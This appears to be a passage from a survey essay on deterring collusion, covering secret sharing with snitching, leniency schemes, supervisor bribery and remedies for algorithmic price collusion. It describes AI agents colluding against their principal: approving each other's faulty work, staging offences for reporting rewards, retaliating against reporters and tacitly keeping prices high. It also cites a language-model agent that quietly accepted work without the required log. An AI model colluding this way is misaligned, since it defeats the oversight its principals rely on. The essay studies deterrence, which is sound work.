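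For one kind of offence, cryptographers have found a way to make the colluders create the proof as they collude. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Sharing with Snitching*, start from secret sharing, in which a dealer splits a secret into n shares so that any t of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. If the secret is 7 and t = 2, the dealer can draw the line 7 + 3x and hand out its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can extend the line back to x = 0 and read off the 7. A single holder learns nothing, because a line through its point could start anywhere. (Real schemes use a finite number system rather than ordinary numbers.)

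Sealed-bid auctions can use threshold secret sharing to keep bids hidden until the auction closes. If t share holders, the number needed to reconstruct a bid, pool their shares early, they can read the bids, and the dealer cannot detect this.

Having the dealer sign each share would not be enough to prove collusion, according to Dziembowski and colleagues. The signature is meant to show where a holder got somebody else's share, but colluders can strip off the signatures before they exchange shares. They can also learn the secret, or just the part they want, through multiparty computation, which lets several machines calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs, in this case their shares. A log of their messages would not prove collusion either. And because the dealer knows every share, a dishonest dealer working with one holder could frame another.

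The solution relies on hashing, a calculation that turns any input into a short, unpredictable code. One machine can compute enormous numbers of hashes quickly, but each hash takes far longer inside a multiparty computation. Rebuilding the secret requires so many hashes that the colluders have to let a single machine do the work. That machine's owner can then turn the list of inputs it hashed into a proof against a partner and send it to a judge, which can be a smart contract holding every shareholder's deposit.

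The scheme comes with two guarantees:

- *Punishability* means that whenever colluders rebuild the secret early, at least one of them can prove it against another. If they try only some of the time, a proof will exist about that often.
- *Unframability* means that nobody can produce a valid proof against an honest holder, except with negligible probability, even if the dealer and all the other holders conspire.

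Even with punishability, some colluders may have no proof. The colluders can all send their shares to one leader, who does the hashing alone and is then the only one able to report. If they draw the leader at random from n members, each has a 1/n chance of holding the evidence. They would presumably prefer a leader who has the most to lose from a betrayal, so the principal has to set the reward high enough to get that member to report.

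Here v is close to 1 for the leader and ε is close to zero, so false reports hardly restrict the reward. But the scheme doesn't help if one party controls t of the shares, since that party has no partner to betray it. A proof also has to reach the judge before the secret is due to become public, because afterwards anyone may know it. And the scheme covers only shared secrets. Two agents that approve each other's faulty work don't rebuild a secret, so they don't create this kind of evidence.

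The hardest assumption to test is that colluders have no practical way to spread the hashing over several machines. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues) objects that colluders might use other means, such as a cloud service that computes on encrypted data. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) have since strengthened the scheme to work even when colluders have help from a trusted third party, such as a smart contract. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) applies similar proofs to other systems, including anonymous credentials and services that generate public random numbers.

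### Proof that cannot name the colluders

Some designs accept a simpler proof, knowledge of the secret itself. *Economically Viable Randomness* (2020) argues that whoever rebuilds the secret must choose between using it to steal and reporting the leak, and sets the reward so that reporting pays better. With 90 shares and a deposit of one coin on each, the colluders could steal at most 30 coins, while an informer would collect all 90. The argument assumes that somebody must hold the whole secret to use it, but multiparty computation may let colluders use the secret without any of them holding all of it.

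A reporter who knows the secret can prove that enough shareholders colluded to recover it, but not which ones. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (2019) therefore lets a reporter accuse only the system as a whole. The reporter gets a reward, and every other participant loses its deposit, whether or not it colluded. Letting reporters choose whom to accuse could be worse, because colluders could blame participants who did not collude. *ETHTID* (2021) raises this worry about its own council of secret-holders, where a reward for informing might lead some members to collude, recover another member's secret and frame that member.

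Gong and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting which groups can rebuild the secret. Suppose that there are seven holders and that only these groups of three can do it:

{1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 7}, {1, 4, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {1, 6, 7}, {3, 5, 7}, {2, 5, 6}.

Any two holders belong to exactly one group. If holders 1 and 4 prove that they know the secret, the third colluder has to be 5, and the principal can punish 5 alone. Holders 1 and 4 can't frame 5, because without a third share they wouldn't know the secret. (Further rules deal with several groups that collude at once.) If any three of the seven could rebuild the secret instead, a rule that rewarded the first reporter and punished everybody else would punish four innocent holders.

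This makes the system less reliable, because only 7 of the 35 possible groups of three holders can now rebuild the secret when they are supposed to. Three absent holders can be enough to block them, whereas under the ordinary arrangement it would take five.

### Offences staged for the reward

Like cartels that report by agreement, AI agents could commit a real offence to collect the reward for reporting it. Idowu and colleagues describe agents that take turns colluding and reporting. Even perfect evidence doesn't prevent this, and neither does the limit based on ε, because the reports are true. They are also likely to be well documented, since the agents supposedly betrayed help prepare the evidence.

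If a group of n agents shares its money, a staged offence brings in the reward plus G, the total gain that the group keeps from the offence itself, and costs the n − 1 partners F each. Staging doesn't pay if

R < (n − 1)F − G.

For a pair with F = 20, the reward has to stay below 20 if the principal takes back all the gains. If each agent keeps a gain of 10, the limit is zero and no reward is safe. This limit can be much tighter than the one from false reports. With the moderate check in the earlier table and the gains taken back, it lowers the maximum reward from 180 to 20, while the minimum stays at 8.75. The strict check requires a reward above 26, so a pair could profit by staging collusion. Doubling the fine to 40 solves this at p = 0.1, because the reward then has to exceed only 22 and can go up to 40.

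The inequality counts only penalties that the principal collects from the colluders, which is a good reason to take deposits in advance. It also assumes that innocent agents don't pay for the reward, which can be false when a design doesn't let the principal identify the colluders. In the example with 90 coins, holders of 61 shares could rebuild the secret, let one of them report it and divide the 90 coins. Having deposited 61 coins, they would make a profit of 29 at the expense of the holders who did nothing.

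*Economically Viable Randomness* points out that an informer can collect the reward through a new account that no side contract covers. The other colluders then can't force the informer to share, so strangers would hesitate to stage an offence together. This risk wouldn't deter agents that trust each other or belong to one operator.

As another safeguard, Liu and colleagues pay nothing for reports made after the collusion has begun to do damage, so an agent can't profit from colluding and then collect the reward too. But this removes the reward for exposing an offence already under way, which may be when a principal most needs the information.

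### What agents know about their own collusion

These calculations assume that an agent knows whether it has something to report, but often it will be unsure. For example, a bystander may have seen some suspicious messages and have nothing to lose if the collusion ends. With the moderate check, a deposit of 20 and a reward of 10, a true report is worth 4 on average and a false one −17, so the bystander should report only if it is more than 81% confident. With a reward of 100, it should report if it is more than about 10% confident. Both rewards are below the limit of 180 that keeps wholly invented reports unprofitable, but the larger one encourages agents to report on weak suspicion.

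The scheme then depends on whether the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. A principal can measure this, along with v and ε, by running trials in which it tells some of the agent's partners to collude and others to behave honestly. The results apply to real work only if agents behave the same way there.

Language-model agents may also report in a form that is hard to check. Idowu and colleagues contrast human whistleblowers, who can produce documents and testimony, with AI agents, which may offer summaries, probabilities or opaque internal data. An agent may also not see its own conduct as collusion. In the joint-task game, one agent wrote in its private notes that it shouldn't automatically reject work without a log. It therefore had something to disclose, but it presented the change as common sense. If asked whether it had colluded, such an agent might sincerely answer no.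 A principal would probably learn more by asking whether it had accepted any work without a complete log, because the principal can check the answer against the records.

Some agents may have nothing to disclose even in this sense. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent can learn a collusive habit through trial and error without any internal state that represents an agreement. Such an agent can't expect a betrayal or decide to commit one. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that leniency is particularly effective against tacit collusion, because each agent has to allow for the chance that another will betray it.

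The principal could instead reward separate agents for watching the others and reporting suspicious patterns. These reports are useful for choosing what to investigate, but they are a poor basis for penalties. Suppose 20 of 1,000 pairs collude, and an observer flags 80% of the colluding pairs and 10% of the honest ones. It flags 16 colluding pairs and 98 honest ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

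Better statistics won't fully solve this, because agents can act alike without coordinating. Idowu and colleagues mention shared training data and similar designs as causes. With AI agents, unlike people, the principal can replay an episode under changed conditions, such as cutting off communication or replacing the partner with an agent that doesn't reciprocate. If the first agent changes its behaviour, it was probably responding to its partner. If it doesn't, the pattern may come from its training, though the harm to the principal could be just as great.

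Where possible, a principal can ban the conduct itself, which avoids having to establish that the agents agreed to collude. In the joint-task game, accepting work without the full log breaks the rule whether or not the two agents discussed it, and the principal can check the records to see whether the log arrived. Collusion on prices is harder to verify because a high price can be innocent, and the principal can identify it as suspicious only by comparing it with competitive behaviour. Idowu and colleagues note that in new applications, nobody may yet know what competitive behaviour looks like.

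## How colluders protect their agreement

Colluders who know that the principal rewards reports can respond by making a report costly. In the reporting game, an agent reports if

R + (p − φ)F > V + L,

where L is its loss if others retaliate. With full immunity (φ = 0), F = 20, p = 0.1 and no reward, the left side is 2. If the agent has no future gain to protect, a threat to take more than 2 from it is enough to keep it quiet. The threat is also cheap, because a partner whose threat works never has to carry it out.

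If the two agents will never meet again, retaliating usually leaves the partner worse off. A purely self-interested partner therefore wouldn't retaliate, although many officials in Abbink and colleagues' experiment did. Repeated dealings give the partner more chances to hurt the reporter and a reason to build a reputation for revenge. Suppose the partner can take 1 from the reporter in every later job, and continued collusion would have earned the reporter another 1 per job. Then V and L both equal δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor.

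| δ | V | L | Reward needed on top of immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | above 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | above 16 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 19 | above 36 |

The principal can't always offer a reward large enough to offset such a threat, because a pair that shares its money could profit from staging offences if the reward exceeded the fine of 20. Lowering V and L directly is safer, for example by giving agents new partners after every job. If the principal moves everyone regularly, a transfer also doesn't reveal who reported.

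### Hiding the reporter in a group

Anonymity can't protect a reporter when only two agents are colluding. If the principal acts on something that only those two knew, the one that kept quiet knows that the other reported it.

In a group of n colluders, each loyal member has n − 1 suspects. If one of them picks a suspect at random and retaliates, the reporter's expected loss is L/(n − 1). With L = 20, the expected loss is 20 in a pair, 10 in a group of three and 2 in a group of eleven. If all ten loyal members of the larger group retaliate separately, it returns to 20, since each has a one-in-ten chance of picking the reporter. But most of the damage then falls on loyal members, which should make the group reluctant to do this.

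Colluders trying to identify a reporter must also suspect bystanders who could have reported. If eight other agents can read the messages between two colluders, a reporter is almost as hard to identify as in a group of ten. Ring signatures prove that some member of a group signed a message without showing which one. They can hide the name on a report, but they can't add suspects.

Leniency can reveal who reported, because everyone can see which member of a convicted group paid no fine. The principal could fine the reporter along with the others and return the money in private, but then other agents would never see the principal keep its promise of leniency.

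In a model by the economist Kapon, whistleblowing is more likely when the principal has a better chance of getting a conviction without it. The principal can also induce more whistleblowing in groups that divide their gains unequally, so colluders have a reason to share evenly.

Waiting for several reports before acting can also make the reports less informative. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models one offender with several potential victims. If the penalty is heavy, an offender who has abused one person has more reason to leave the others alone. A real victim can then expect the others to have nothing to report, which makes her less willing to report. Reports become almost uninformative to a court, and abuse becomes common. One remedy is a lighter penalty. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds a similar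 problem when witnesses risk retaliation and a court pools their accusations to decide whether the accused committed at least one offence.

### Acting without a report and ignoring some reports

Even a single witness is partly protected if the principal sometimes intervenes without a report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study an offender who can threaten the only witness. The principal can't verify what the witness says, but it can choose how often to intervene after a report and how often without one. The offender sees whether the principal intervenes and can threaten to retaliate whenever it does.

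Suppose an intervention, such as a close audit, lowers a guilty agent's payoff by 20 and leaves an innocent agent's unchanged. Retaliating harshly enough to silence the witness lowers the offender's payoff by another 20 each time. If the principal acts on every report and never otherwise, an intervention proves that the witness talked. The threat of retaliation therefore keeps the witness quiet, so the principal never intervenes and the offender never has to take the loss from retaliating.

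If the principal also intervenes in 30% of cases without a report, the offender has to carry out his threat in those cases even though the witness kept quiet. Making the threat therefore loses him 0.3 × (20 + 20) = 12 on average. He still makes it, because otherwise the witness would report and he would lose 20. But if the principal acts on only 55% of reports, the offender loses an average of 0.55 × 20 = 11 without the threat, so he drops it.

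| Principal acts after a report | Principal acts without a report | Offender's cost if he threatens | Offender's cost if he doesn't | Chance that an offence leads to an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| 100% | 30% | 12 | 20 | 30% |
| 55% | 30% | 12 | 11 | 55% |

An offender who gains 15 from the offence goes ahead under all three policies. But ignoring almost half of the reports raises the chance that the principal intervenes against him from 30% to 55%, because the witness is then free to report. This is why Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too readily to reports stops receiving them. With these numbers, the offender drops his threat only if intervention is less than twice as likely after a report as without one.

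The policy requires the principal to leave alone some agents that it believes are guilty and to intervene against many that nobody has accused. It therefore suits audits better than fines, which would hurt innocent agents too.

The number of unverified reports can also be misleading. Under the first policy in the table, the principal receives no reports even though every offender goes ahead. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a principal can still use such reports to compare policies if it accounts for how each policy affects what witnesses say. In the example, the principal could raise both chances of intervening by a fifth, from 55% to 66% and from 30% to 36%. Offending would then cost the offender 14.4 with a threat and 13.2 without one, so he still wouldn't make a threat. The witness's choice wouldn't change either, because the benefit of an intervention and the risk of retaliation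 would rise in the same proportion. A fall in reports would therefore mean that the offenders who stood to gain between 11 and 13.2 had given up.

### When leniency helps the colluders

Leniency can also give colluders a way to threaten partners who might cheat, as immunity may have done for the bribers in Engel and colleagues' experiment. In *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005) work out when moderate leniency makes this threat strong enough to sustain a one-off deal. The parties keep evidence of the deal, and whoever delivered first threatens to give it to the authorities if the other cheats.

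In the bribery example, a firm pays an official 6 for an undeserved contract worth 16. Inspectors find the evidence with probability 0.1. A conviction means a fine of 20 for each of them and the loss of the contract and the bribe. These are the firm's payoffs once it has paid the bribe.

| The official's action | Firm stays silent | Firm reports, half the fine | Firm reports, no fine | Firm reports, no fine and a reward of 15 |
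|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the money and does nothing | −8 | −16 | −6 | 9 |
| Awards the contract | 6.4 | −16 | −6 | 9 |

If a firm that reports a bribe still pays half the fine, it won't report an official who takes the bribe and does nothing. The official can cheat safely, so the firm never pays him. With full immunity, the firm does better to report an official who cheats than to stay silent (−6 against −8), but worse to report one who delivers (−6 against 6.4). Its threat to report cheating and its promise of silence if he delivers are therefore both credible, and the deal goes ahead.

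The threat is credible whenever the reporter's reduced fine is no more than the fine it can expect if it stays silent (φ ≤ p). Leniency starts to favour reporting at the same point in the reporting game. The principal can keep the threat from being credible by keeping φ above p for both parties, but leniency then becomes much less effective against long-running collusion.

Buccirossi and Spagnolo prefer to offer at least one party a reward larger than the most it could expect from the deal. In the example, the reward must exceed 12.4 for the firm or about 9.2 for the official. With a reward of 15, the firm would report even an official who had delivered. The official can foresee this, so he refuses the deal. Leniency between these two extremes, including full immunity without a reward, makes the one-off deal possible.

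Moderate leniency can also make repeated deals more stable. Without it, an official who wants to cheat can keep the bribe. If leniency would lead the firm to report him for that, his best way to cheat is to report first, which means giving up the bribe. Cheating then earns him less, so the deal can survive between less patient partners.

Colluders can protect their agreement by keeping evidence of it, but inspectors might find that evidence. In Buccirossi and Spagnolo's model, the authorities couldn't convict anyone without it. Keeping evidence may still cost less than hiring the Mafia to enforce the deal, or than tying up money in bonds as two cloud services might. AI agents on a platform that records all their messages would take no extra risk, because the evidence exists anyway. The danger of collusion is greatest when the agents take turns doing favours, such as when one approves faulty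 work today in return for an approval tomorrow.

Leniency is less dangerous when colluders can already enforce their deal by violence. If one party is known to take revenge, letting that party deliver first is enough to make the other deliver too. Buccirossi and Spagnolo find that leniency can't make such a deal easier. But it breaks the deal only if the reward exceeds the reporter's maximum gain and the authorities can protect the reporter from revenge.

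### Bribing the supervisor

Colluders can also bribe the supervisor the principal has sent to watch them. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) was the first paper to model such bribes between an agent and its supervisor. Suppose that an agent can do a job cheaply but claims that the job is hard, and so collects 10 more than it needs. The supervisor learns the truth and can prove it. The agent will pay up to 10 for a false report, so the principal has to offer the supervisor 10 for a true one. The principal then gains nothing, as Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) point out in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, because the 10 it recovers from the agent goes to the supervisor, whose wage it also has to pay.

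A heavier penalty for the agent can make collusion more expensive to prevent, because the agent will pay a larger bribe to avoid a bad report. If a bad report costs the agent a fine of 20 as well as the 10, it will pay up to 30. For this reason, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) find in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that maximum deterrence isn't desirable.

In Tirole's framework, the principal can always do as well with a contract that prevents bribes as with one that tolerates them. A contract that prevents them reduces what the agent can gain from a false report and gives the supervisor less discretion, but it also lowers output and makes less use of what the supervisor knows. Real organisations do have bribery, however, and later models explain why a principal might tolerate some of it.

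In their 1996 paper, Kofman and Lawarrée propose adding a second supervisor who is as corruptible as the first. If the two supervisors' reports differ, the principal rewards the one with proof and punishes the other. The agent never pays more than 10 in total, so it can offer each supervisor at most 5. With a reward and a punishment of 6 each, a supervisor's payoffs on top of the wage are as follows.

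| This supervisor | Other tells the truth | Other lies |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 6 |
| Lies for a bribe of 5 | −1 | 5 |

Telling the truth is a dominant strategy. When both agents tell the truth, the principal pays no reward, and its only extra cost is the second wage.

The principal could save part of that wage by sending the second supervisor only half the time, and only after the first reports nothing wrong. Kofman and Lawarrée show that this fails if second supervisors never know their position or if they always know it. As long as the reward can't exceed the 10 at stake, the agent can afford to bribe both supervisors. Heavier punishment doesn't help, because if all supervisors lie, none of them expects to be exposed.

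The solution is to tell the second supervisor only sometimes that he is second. A supervisor who knows this also knows that the first has lied, so he can be sure of the reward and will demand a bribe at least as large. The agent doesn't know whether the second supervisor has been told, and having already paid the first, it can't afford to offer that much every time. The first supervisor therefore risks exposure. If the principal tells half of the second supervisors, a reward of 9 and a punishment above 21 prevent collusion. Sending two supervisors every time required a punishment of only 6, so the principal saves on wages only if it can punish severely.

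Both designs assume that the supervisors can't talk to each other and don't interact repeatedly. Kofman and Lawarrée think this is realistic when the principal can draw from a large pool of supervisors.

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes randomising the reward that the principal offers a single supervisor for a true report, and keeping the amount secret from the agent. Suppose the agent would lose 10 from a true report. If the reward is always 5, a bribe of 5 buys silence. If the reward is either 0 or 5 with equal probability, and only the supervisor knows which, the agent can pay 5 to be safe, or offer almost nothing and lose 10 in the half of cases where the reward is 5. Either way it expects to lose about 5, but the average reward on offer has fallen from 5 to 2.5. Ortner and Chassang warn that whether random rewards are best depends on what private information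 the parties already have.

Colluders may also bribe the officials who handle reports. In *Corruption, organized crime and the bright side of subversion of law*, Gamba, Immordino and Piccolo model crime bosses who do this once the law offers their subordinates an amnesty for cooperating. A principal that uses AI agents to judge reports would have to guard those agents against bribery too.

### When the principal breaks its promise

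Once an agent has reported, the principal has its evidence and no immediate reason to pay for it. Suppose that it promised immunity from a fine of 20 and a reward of 11. By breaking its word, it collects the reporter's fine and keeps the reward, a gain of 31. If the scheme prevents harm worth 5 per period and would collapse once agents saw the broken promise, keeping the promise pays only if

5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 31,

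which requires the principal to have a δ of at least 0.86. A principal that is about to end a project, or that can hide what it did, has less reason to keep its word.

Agents will take this into account. Let h be the chance that they think the principal will honour its promise, and assume that otherwise a reporter pays the full fine and gets no reward. An agent reports if

hR − (1 − h)F + pF > V + L.

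If the principal offers only immunity, and there is no future gain or retaliation, this reduces to h > 1 − p. At p = 0.1, agents must be more than 90% sure the principal will keep its promise. If they judge it by its record, one broken promise in ten is enough to stop them from reporting. In the earlier example with V = 12 and a reward of 11, they would have to be about 97% sure. A reward of 20 lowers this to 75%, but it also raises the principal's gain from cheating, from 31 to 40.

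A principal's promise of leniency, even if honest, can also fail to protect a reporter if it covers only some of the penalties the reporter risks. Luz and Spagnolo (2017), in *Leniency, Collusion, Corruption, and Whistleblowing*, describe cartels that rig bids for public contracts and also bribe officials. A firm with immunity for the cartel may still face charges for the bribes. Suppose the fine is 15 for the bribes and 20 for the cartel, and the authorities have a one-in-ten chance of discovering both offences if the firm stays silent. The firm pays 15 for certain if it reports, but its expected fine is only 0.1 × (20 + 15) = 3.5 if it doesn't, so it stays silent. FREE Policy Brief (2016) suggests a single office where firms and individuals can report several offences together and get leniency for all of them.

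A principal that breaks its promises will struggle to regain trust, because nobody will report to it and give it a chance to show that it now keeps its word. Silence also becomes safer for each colluder, which no longer has to fear that its partner will report first. The principal can avoid relying on its reputation by putting the reward beyond its own reach in advance, as the client does in the Traitor's contract. This precaution may matter even more for promises made to AI systems. But it secures only the payment, so the reporter still has to trust the principal not to use the confession against it in some other way.

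## Pricing algorithms and protection for the first to undercut

The schemes described so far mostly reward an agent for disclosing an agreement. Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without making an agreement, which leaves nothing to disclose. A principal can instead reward undercutting, which every price cartel has to prevent.

### How algorithms learn not to undercut

Suppose two sellers produce at no cost, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units per period, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If they compete, each charges 4 and earns 32. If both charge 6, the price that maximizes their joint profit, each earns 36. A seller that cuts its price to 5 while its rival stays at 6 earns 40. If the rival then drops to 4 for good and the first seller follows, each earns 32 from then on. The first seller gains 4 in the period when it cuts its price and loses 4 in every later period. At a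 discount factor of 0.9, those losses have a present value of 36.

An algorithm can learn this by trial and error. In Q-learning, the method used in most of these experiments, the algorithm estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimate after every period. If rivals respond to its price cuts by charging less, its estimate for undercutting falls and it stops undercutting. Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that two such algorithms can settle on high prices without exchanging a message.

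*Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (Banerjee, 2026) replaced the table of estimates with a neural network. Each seller saw both current prices and how the rival's price had recently moved. Over 100 training runs, the trained sellers charged 1.6461 on average, between the competitive price of 1.4729 and the monopoly price of 1.9250.

To test whether punishment supported this price, Banerjee forced one seller to change its price and hold it for five periods. The other seller lowered its price by 0.074 after a cut of about 0.24, and raised it by 0.099 after a rise of about 0.16. The retaliation against the cut was mild, but it went in the direction that protects a high price. By contrast, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that standard Q-learning sellers punish price increases as well as cuts, which makes it harder to interpret their behaviour as defending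 a cartel.

### The two-stage price drop rule

Banerjee first proposed protecting undercutters in 2023, with a rule for online platforms. If a seller cuts its price and a rival later cuts too, the platform tops up the first seller's revenue to what it earned just after its own cut. Idowu and colleagues cite this work for a scheme in which the first agent to abandon a collusive pattern also hands over its logs. Banerjee's rule requires only records of prices and sales, not logs or an admission.

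In the two-seller market, A makes the first cut and B retaliates.

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's revenue from sales | Top-up | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| A cuts | 5 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| B retaliates | 5 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Every later period | 4 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 40 |

A harsher price war would only increase the top-up. If B didn't retaliate, A would keep earning 40 from its customers. So whatever B does, A earns more by cutting its price than the 36 it would get from collusion, and it no longer matters how patient A is.

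To keep the top-up, A has to hold its price in the period when B first retaliates, and afterwards stay within the range of prices that the retaliating sellers charged in the previous period. It also can't sell more than the 8 units it sold after its cut. A then has the same revenue and produces no more, so its profit can't fall below what it earned from the cut. The platform doesn't need to know A's costs.

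If the rule works as intended, the platform never pays. Both A and B can gain by cutting their price from any level above 4, so no price above 4 is stable. At 4, a seller that cut to 3 would earn 30 instead of 32, and the guarantee would only lock in the lower amount. Sellers that understand this drop their prices to 4 as soon as the rule starts. This initial drop doesn't trigger a top-up, because the rule counts only cuts from the prices sellers charge in the first period after it starts.

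The sellers must still believe that the platform would pay. Banerjee notes that a single platform might not have enough money, particularly if it also had to compensate a seller for a price war on other platforms. A platform that takes a share of revenue may also prefer high prices. He suggests that regulators require the rule in such cases. They could check compliance using past prices, quantities and top-ups.

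The rule doesn't distinguish retaliation from an ordinary price cut. If inputs became cheaper and both sellers lowered their prices, the platform would have to compensate whichever cut first, paying for competition it would have had anyway.

Banerjee tested a modified version of the rule on Q-learning sellers. Without the rule, they charged 1.6886 on average, about 15% above the competitive price of 1.47. With it, they charged 1.5860, about 8% above. The platform paid no top-ups in any test of the trained sellers. But prices fell only about halfway to the competitive price, which perfectly rational sellers would have reached.

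In this version, the platform guaranteed profit instead of revenue, so it had to estimate the sellers' costs. The guarantee still removed at least a quarter of the markup when those estimates were between 10% too low and 25% too high.

### Staged price wars

Two sellers could also stage a price war to collect the platform's top-up. Suppose A cuts from 6 to 5, as before, and B responds with a token cut to 5.9. Under the original rule, A may then raise its price to match B's. Each earns about 36 from sales, and the platform tops A up to 40. Together they make 76 per period, compared with 72 from plain collusion and 64 from competition, while customers pay almost as much as they would under plain collusion. The sellers could share the gains by swapping roles in another market.

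Banerjee's proof leaves this out by assuming that a cartel keeps prices the same until somebody cheats. He defends the assumption by citing cases such as the lysine and vitamin cartels, which fixed quantities or market shares. He also argues that changing prices would require a lot of communication, which could later serve as evidence, and that erratic production would be hard to sustain. These reasons are weaker for algorithms, which can learn to alternate prices without exchanging messages. In his simulations, 16 of 128 runs ended in price cycles. He excluded these runs from the average prices, but the platform paid nothing in them either, so the sellers evidently hadn't learned to collect top-ups.

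The version for algorithms makes a token price war unprofitable because it requires the first seller to keep its lower price. With A held at 5 and B at 5.9, the two would make about 71, less than from plain collusion. B would do better to cut to 4.25, bringing the joint total back to 76. The platform would then pay 8.75 per period, but its customers would get much lower prices. A time limit on top-ups would cap this cost but weaken the protection for a seller facing a long price war.

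### An order book for undercutters

In Banerjee's 2026 paper, a seller that undercuts far enough receives customers instead of a top-up. A platform or an independent buying agent collects buyers' promises to purchase for several periods from whichever seller offers a low enough price. These promises form the order book. The seller that wins it keeps those customers at the agreed price even if rivals retaliate. All other buyers continue to choose freely.

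In the main experiment, half of the buyers commit for five periods. To win them, a seller must charge at least 0.236 less than the average price of the previous ten periods. The table applies the paper's demand formula to 1,000 potential buyers, with both sellers starting at 1.71 and a production cost of 1 per unit.

| Situation | A's profit without the book | A's profit with the book |
|---|---|---|
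| Both charge 1.71 | 306 | 306 |
| A cuts to 1.47, B stays at 1.71 | 312 | 392 |
| B matches the cut | 222 | 347 |

If B matches A's cut in the second period, A earns about 1,200 over five periods without the book and 1,780 with it. Staying at 1.71 would have earned A 1,530, so the cut is profitable only with the book. Once both charge 1.47, roughly the competitive price, neither seller has a reason to cut further, because winning another book would require a price of 1.24 and earn the seller 200 instead of 222.

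The book also offers less to sellers that cooperate, because no outside money comes in. Suppose A wins the book, then returns to 1.71 for everybody else, and B never retaliates. Together they earn 542 in each remaining period, which is less than the 612 they would earn by leaving the price alone but well above the 445 they would earn by competing. Sellers could therefore use this arrangement to limit their losses.

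Banerjee trained new sellers with the book in force from the beginning. Their average price was 1.5647, compared with 1.6461 for sellers trained without it. Without the book, the average price was 0.1732 above the competitive price. The book reduced that gap by 0.0814, or about 47%. When one seller's costs were 20% higher than the other's, it reduced the gap by about 36%.

The book could lower prices without weakening punishment, because the seller who wins it gets all the committed buyers at once (392 instead of 312 in the example). Banerjee therefore started trained sellers at the same high prices, forced one to make a qualifying cut, and then let both choose freely. He counted the profit in the period of the cut separately from the later losses. With the book, the later losses were smaller, and a cut that lost money without it became profitable.

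How long the buyers commit matters too. When half of them committed for only one period, the average price was 1.6558, no lower than without a book. When they committed for three, five or eight periods, it was about 1.57. Because a one-period book still offers a prize, this result supports the claim that a book lowers prices mainly by protecting the first seller to undercut from later retaliation. Participation also has to be high. With only 10% or 20% of buyers committed, prices ranged from 1.65 to 1.68, slightly above the level without a book, although the increases weren't statistically reliable. A principal that buys from the sellers itself could commit part of its own demand, whereas a platform would first have to recruit half of its customers.

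### Training sellers not to retaliate

Top-ups and order books make retaliation hurt less but don't prevent it. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, instead change how sellers learn so that they don't retaliate at all. Their method, CURB, compares the prices a seller sets after its rival cooperates with those it sets after its rival undercuts, and subtracts a penalty from the seller's reward in proportion to the difference.

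They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For example, if a seller always charges 6 after cooperation, but after a cut charges 4 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, the distance is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the seller loses 0.4 in every period that it remains disposed to retaliate, even while nobody is undercutting.

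Sivachandran and Paleja prove that if the penalty is strong enough, two sellers can't settle into an equilibrium that relies on threats. The proof doesn't cover three or more sellers. Even with two, it doesn't ensure low prices, because both could learn to charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other does. CURB therefore also adds invented experiences to the training data, in which a seller undercuts and nobody retaliates. This addition isn't backed by a proof, but it turned out to be necessary, since the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion. The invented experiences alone hardly changed it.

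With both parts, CURB almost eliminated collusion among Q-learning sellers in the tests. On an index where 0 stands for competitive profits and 1 for monopoly profits, two sellers scored 0.88 without CURB and 0.003 with it at a penalty strength of 0.2. Three sellers needed a strength of 0.5 to get close to zero. CURB also worked when sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion among neural-network sellers.

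These results are much better than those of the order book, but CURB requires control over the sellers' training, which a company that trains its own agents has and a marketplace usually doesn't. An independent seller would have little reason to adopt a method that lowers its profits. Sivachandran and Paleja also leave open whether CURB would help where something other than punishment keeps prices high. The same doubt applies to top-ups and order books, since a seller that doesn't fear retaliation gains little from protection against it.

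### One seller that ignores threats

A principal might not need to change every seller. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study what happens if one member of a colluding group switches to a no-regret strategy. Over time, such a strategy earns on average about as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices rivals charged. It doesn't account for how the seller's own cuts might have changed those prices, so the threat of retaliation doesn't deter a seller who uses it. Collina and colleagues use this strategy to model a person who sets prices by hand among AI sellers.

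In this market, N sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, production is free, and the cheapest seller serves everybody. If the sellers collude at a price of 1 and share the market equally, each earns 1/N. Their strategies were in equilibrium before one seller switched to a different strategy, so that seller can't earn noticeably more than 1/N after switching. Otherwise, it would already have had a reason to switch.

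This limits what the others can charge. If all of them were above some price p more than 1/(Np) of the time, the no-regret seller could have earned more than 1/N by always charging p. Adding up this limit over all possible prices gives an average market price of at most

(ln N + 1)/N.

The price falls from 1 to about 0.06 with 100 sellers and to 0.33 with ten. With two sellers it can stay as high as 0.85, so the result is of little use against a colluding pair.

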